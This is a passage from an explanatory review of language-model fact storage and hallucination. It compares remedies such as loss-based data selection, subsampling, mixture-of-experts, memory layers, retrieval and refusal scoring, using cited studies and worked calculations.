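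Ye and colleagues' remedy limits the number of facts in the training data and evens out how often they appear. It relies only on the training loss, and *Cram Less to Fit More* describes the idea in terms that amount to three steps:

1. Use the model's loss to tell which facts it is able to learn.
2. Skip the facts that take up space without becoming learnable.
3. Put more emphasis on the rarer facts that the model can learn.

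Suppose three birthdays each start with a loss of 8.5 bits, the level of a random guess. After some training, the loss is 0.1 bits for a film star, 4 bits for a minor politician and still 8.5 bits for a private citizen. The film star's birthday needs few further appearances and the politician's deserves more, while the private citizen's can go. (These numbers are invented.)

On partly artificial datasets, where each fact had many possible answers, selection raised accuracy to the capacity limit. Ye and colleagues then trained a model with 110 million parameters from scratch on Wikipedia text. With selection, it memorised 1.3 times as many facts as with standard training, and matched a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full dataset. Its general language abilities did not decline.

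The first comparison shows that standard training had left the small network well short of what it could store. The second is weaker evidence about storage than it seems. At 2 bits per parameter, the small network could hold about 220 million bits and the large one 2.6 billion, almost twelve times as much. Yet the large network recalled only about 1.3 times as many facts as the small one did under standard training, so something other than storage probably limited it, such as too few exposures to rare facts. The large network might have gained from selection too.

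### What the discarded facts cost

When selection removes a fact from the training data, the model can only guess at it, unless it can infer the answer from something else. In the adapter example, training on 2,048 of the 28,672 facts instead of all of them would raise accuracy across the whole set only from 11.6% to about 15.6%, because the model would be guessing on 93% of the questions.

Pruning helps because ordinary training does not ignore surplus facts, so the developer has to remove them beforehand. Wang and colleagues argue that more data need not hurt an ideal learner, because such a learner can ignore surplus facts and its lowest possible error never rises. They point out that total error can rise with more data only if there is another cause, such as interference between facts or a test that concentrates on the facts that compete.

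Even so, dropping facts is not always close to the ideal. Suppose a memory has half the bits it needs to store every answer. The percentages below come from Wang and colleagues' rate-distortion formula.

| Possible answers to each question | Correct if the learner stores half the facts exactly and guesses the rest | Correct with the best possible use of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 74% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 55% |

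A rough record of every fact is much better than an exact record of half when each fact has ten possible answers. But a rough record rarely identifies the right answer among a million, so dropping half the facts then does little harm. This fits the success of selection on facts with many possible answers, and suggests that selection would help less on facts with only a few.

Loss also doesn't measure how much a fact matters. A rare side effect of a medicine may appear in few documents and be hard to learn, yet a wrong answer about it could do more harm than a hundred wrong answers about birthdays. Xu and colleagues also urge caution because of a 2020 result by Vitaly Feldman, who worked on the selection method too. He showed that when data contains many small subgroups, near-optimal prediction can require memorising labels that appear only rarely. Removing such examples could therefore harm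 predictions about new cases as well as recall of old ones.

When the training material follows a rule, pruning also removes evidence for the rule. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) tests pruning on strings from an artificial language. The researchers ranked the training strings by a reference model's loss and kept a third of them, taken from the easiest, middle or hardest part of the ranking. Two other training schemes in the study led to lower loss on new strings and less memorisation than any of the three pruned datasets. Selecting data by loss helps when the material consists of arbitrary facts, but these results give no reason to use it when the material shares a pattern.

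### Fewer biographies or shorter ones

Models failed to learn Gu and colleagues' invented biographies when the biographies made up too small a share of the training text, so the researchers proposed two simpler remedies. Random subsampling keeps a random part of the biographies and gives that part the same share of the text that the full set had. Compact rephrasing adds short versions of the biographies to the full ones.

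Both remedies make each remaining fact more frequent within its source. In Gu and colleagues' formula, a model begins to learn at a critical mixing ratio r, and the odds r/(1 − r) are inversely proportional to this frequency. Their 70-million-parameter model began to learn at a ratio of about 0.3. By the formula, keeping half the biographies would double the frequency and halve the odds, lowering the ratio to about 0.18, though the formula fitted the main experiments only roughly.

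In the earlier knapsack example, the learner had room for four blocks. At a mixing ratio of 0.2, it filled all four with web patterns and stored no biographies.

| Change | Biographies stored | Rise in loss per token of web text |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 |
| Raise the mixing ratio to 0.3 | All | 0.35 |
| Keep half the biographies | Half | 0.15 |
| Add short versions that make each fact 1.9 times as frequent | All | 0.35 |

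With half the people removed, the biographies fill one block instead of two. That block is now worth 0.200, more than the third block of web patterns at 0.160, so the learner stores it and loses only the fourth block of web patterns. Using short versions keeps everyone in the data, but the biographies then displace two blocks of web patterns. The figure of 1.9 is based on full biographies of 80 tokens and short ones of 20, with short versions making up 30% of the biography text. In this example, rephrasing displaces as much general knowledge as raising the mixing ratio, but it leaves the amount of web text unchanged, which would matter for a model still learning from each additional page.

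Short versions also risk brittle memorisation, because a model might store a fact as part of a bare list and then fail to use it in a sentence. Keeping the full biographies in the mixture partly guards against this, because they state each fact in ordinary wording.

Random subsampling drops facts at random, whereas selection by loss can keep the ones the model is close to learning. The difference should be small for Gu and colleagues' biographies, which were equally common and equally hard to learn, and larger for real text. Neither remedy can show whether the model failed to learn the biographies because it lacked capacity or because it never started learning them, since both make the remaining facts more frequent, which should help in either case.

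### More parameters for the same computation

An ordinary network uses every parameter to process every token, so doubling the storage roughly doubles the computation. A mixture-of-experts model avoids this by replacing part of each layer with several alternatives, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. A model with 100 billion parameters might use only 10 billion for any one token, but it can store facts in all 100 billion.

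In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with biographies, networks with 32 experts stored about 1.3 times less per parameter than ordinary networks after 1,000 exposures to each fact, but they used only 8.8% of their parameters on each token. If computation is proportional to the number of parameters in use, they stored nearly nine times as much as ordinary networks for the same computation.

The results for released models are less favourable. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) relates models' recall of different topics to their size and to how well the training data covers each topic. Mixture-of-experts models did worse than a curve fitted to ordinary models predicts for their total parameter count. The study did not control how the models were trained, so other differences between them could be responsible. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks were also trained on each fact far more often than a released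 model is trained on a rare one.

The same study shows that extra parameters may help little with the rarest material. Its measure of coverage runs from about 1.2 million for climate change to 32 for school dropout prevention in rural areas. By the fitted curve, a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on a low-frequency topic, roughly 30 times as many as the largest model tested. At 2 bits each, those parameters could hold 100 trillion bits, far more than a few dozen documents contain. As with Kandpal and colleagues' extrapolation, a shortage of storage can't explain a number that large. According to the study, better data should help most with topics that models can almost recall, and retrieval may suit topics they are far from recalling.

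Another way to add storage is to attach a large table of entries. In a memory layer, the network compares its current activations with a set of keys and reads the entries whose keys match best. Simpler designs use the tokens themselves to select entries. Either way, the network reads only a few entries at a time, so the table can grow with little extra computation.

*Beyond N-gram* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that tables indexed by tokens often make poor use of their parameters. Rare items appear too seldom for training to set their entries properly, so an empty slot does not help the model store a fact it sees only twice. Separate slots can also end up holding nearly the same content. The paper's own design compresses the part of the table that serves rare items.

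Adapters also add storage, but little per parameter. Guo and Li estimate that their small transformers, trained from scratch, stored close to 2 bits per parameter, about ten times as much as their rank-4 adapters. At those rates, storing a million bits would take about 500,000 parameters in a network trained from scratch and about 5.9 million in an adapter. They attribute the gap to the fact that LoRA can make only limited adjustments to the original model's behaviour.

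### Looking facts up

Retrieval keeps facts in documents outside the network. When someone asks a question, a search program adds the most relevant passages to the prompt, and the model uses them to answer. Guo and Li note that the memory budget in their theorem is then no longer the limiting factor.

Retrieval doesn't save space. A one-billion-parameter network could hold the details of 42 million invented people, but storing them as text at 100 characters each would take about 4 gigabytes, twice the size of the network. However, disk space is cheap, and adding or correcting a record takes no training. Unlike a network's parameters, a retrieval database can also store a fact that appears in one document as easily as one that appears in a million.

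Models did well on Kandpal and colleagues' questions about the rarest facts when the prompt contained the relevant paragraph. This test shows what a model can do with a perfect search. In practice, the search may miss the passage or return a misleading one, and the developer pays for the search and the longer prompt on every question.

Adding more passages to the prompt to make up for a poor search can bring the overload back. Wang and colleagues suggest that facts in a long prompt compete for limited effective attention, much as facts in training compete for storage. By their formula, each added fact would leave less room for the others. They offer this as an analogy, and nobody has measured how much information a model can effectively use from a real prompt.

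Retrieval also supplies facts but not computation, so a model that can't follow a long list of swaps gains nothing from finding the list in a document.

### What a refusal changes

A model that refuses questions it would have got wrong gives fewer false answers, but it doesn't recall any more facts. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that training and testing both push models towards guessing, for reasons mostly unrelated to storage.

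Kalai and colleagues' argument about training starts by using a language model to test whether statements are true. Half the statements are true and half are false ones chosen at random. A statement passes the test if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. Each false statement that passes adds 1/(2E) to the test's error rate. The model also generates that statement with a probability above 1/E, so the statement adds at least twice as much to the model's rate of false output. They extend this to the test's other mistakes for models whose probabilities are well calibrated in a weak sense. The model's rate of false output is then at least about twice the test's error rate, provided false statements far outnumber true ones.

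No learner can pass such a test on arbitrary facts it has never seen. Kalai and colleagues use the share of facts that appear exactly once in training to estimate how many other facts are missing from the data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, they expect a model that has only been pretrained to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. Unlimited storage would not prevent these errors, because the missing birthdays were never in the data.

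Later training can teach a model to refuse, but most benchmarks discourage refusals. If only correct answers score, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average and a refusal is worth nothing. If a wrong answer instead loses L points, a guess that is right with probability p scores p − (1 − p) × L on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer when p is above 50%, and with a penalty of 9 points, when p is above 90%.

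Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to make models decline to answer, using 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and gave no answer if they did not. The table shows the results before and after this check. The figures are calculated from the published scores, so each could be off by about a point.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
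|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The check removed many more wrong answers than right ones, but it left every model with fewer correct answers, so a developer who judged the models by accuracy alone would reject it. Between about a fifth and a third of the extra refusals replaced correct answers.

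Kalai and colleagues therefore propose writing the scoring rule into each question. Without the check, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 when the penalty was 1 point per error. Adding the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero, where the researchers used it to pick the better of the two answers. The models were still overconfident. Without the check, all four scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, so they would have scored higher by refusing every question.

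These tests may not match ordinary use, since people rarely tell a model how sure it should be. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that sorting responses into correct, wrong and refused leaves no place for a hedged answer such as "I would guess".

### Whether a model can tell what it has stored

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Guo and Li's theorem qualifies this conclusion. Their ideal learner has seen every true statement, which removes the main source of error identified in the OpenAI paper. But when it is short of memory, it assigns some falsehoods the same confidence as facts, so it cannot avoid those errors by abstaining when uncertain.

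Guo and Li's formula for accept-or-reject decisions describes what a learner gives up by refusing more often. The table shows the minimum share of falsehoods that a learner with 4 bits per fact must accept.

| Facts the learner fails to recognise | Falsehoods it accepts |
|---|---|
| None | 6.25% |
| 10% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 0.1% |

Rejecting 10% of the facts reduces false acceptances about as much as increasing memory from four to five bits per fact would, but with the extra bit the learner could still recognise every fact. This trade-off applies whether the learner decides using a raw probability or a single score from a long chain of checks.

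The consistency test suggests that real models fall between the two accounts. Many wrong answers changed when the models answered again, so the models had a usable sign of uncertainty. But after the check, between 9% and 20% of questions still had wrong answers that the models had judged consistent. We would expect such errors from a memory that can't separate some falsehoods from facts, although mistakes in the training text could also produce them.

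Training a model to refuse may do more than adjusting a threshold after training, because it can change how much of the network's capacity is used for facts. When Guo and Li gave more weight to recognising facts during training, their small transformers accepted many more falsehoods and stored less information per fact. They therefore recommend emphasising the rejection of falsehoods. The network's storage capacity would still limit any gain in stored information.

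### Matching remedies to failures

The ratings in the last column refer to the failure named in the same row.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting facts by loss | Surplus or unequally common facts keep recall below capacity | The model can't recall the discarded facts | Moderate: direct training comparisons, but with a small model |
| Random subsampling | Each fact is too rare within a small source | Loss of the discarded facts and some general patterns | Moderate: controlled experiments, with the cause still in dispute |
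| Compact rephrasing | Each fact is too rare within a small source | Rewriting the source, and less room for general patterns | Moderate, for the same reason |
| Mixture-of-experts models | Storage is too small for the computation available | Hardware must hold every parameter, and each stores somewhat less | Strong for facts with many exposures, weak for rare ones |
| Lookup tables and memory layers | Storage is too small for the computation available | Large tables whose rare entries get little training | Limited for rare facts |
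| Retrieval | Facts are missing from the network or too rare to learn | A search for every question, and errors when it fails | Strong when the right passage is in the prompt, weaker for imperfect searches |
| Refusing to answer | The model gives confident false answers | Some correct answers become refusals | Strong for reducing false answers, with no gain in the number of facts recalled |
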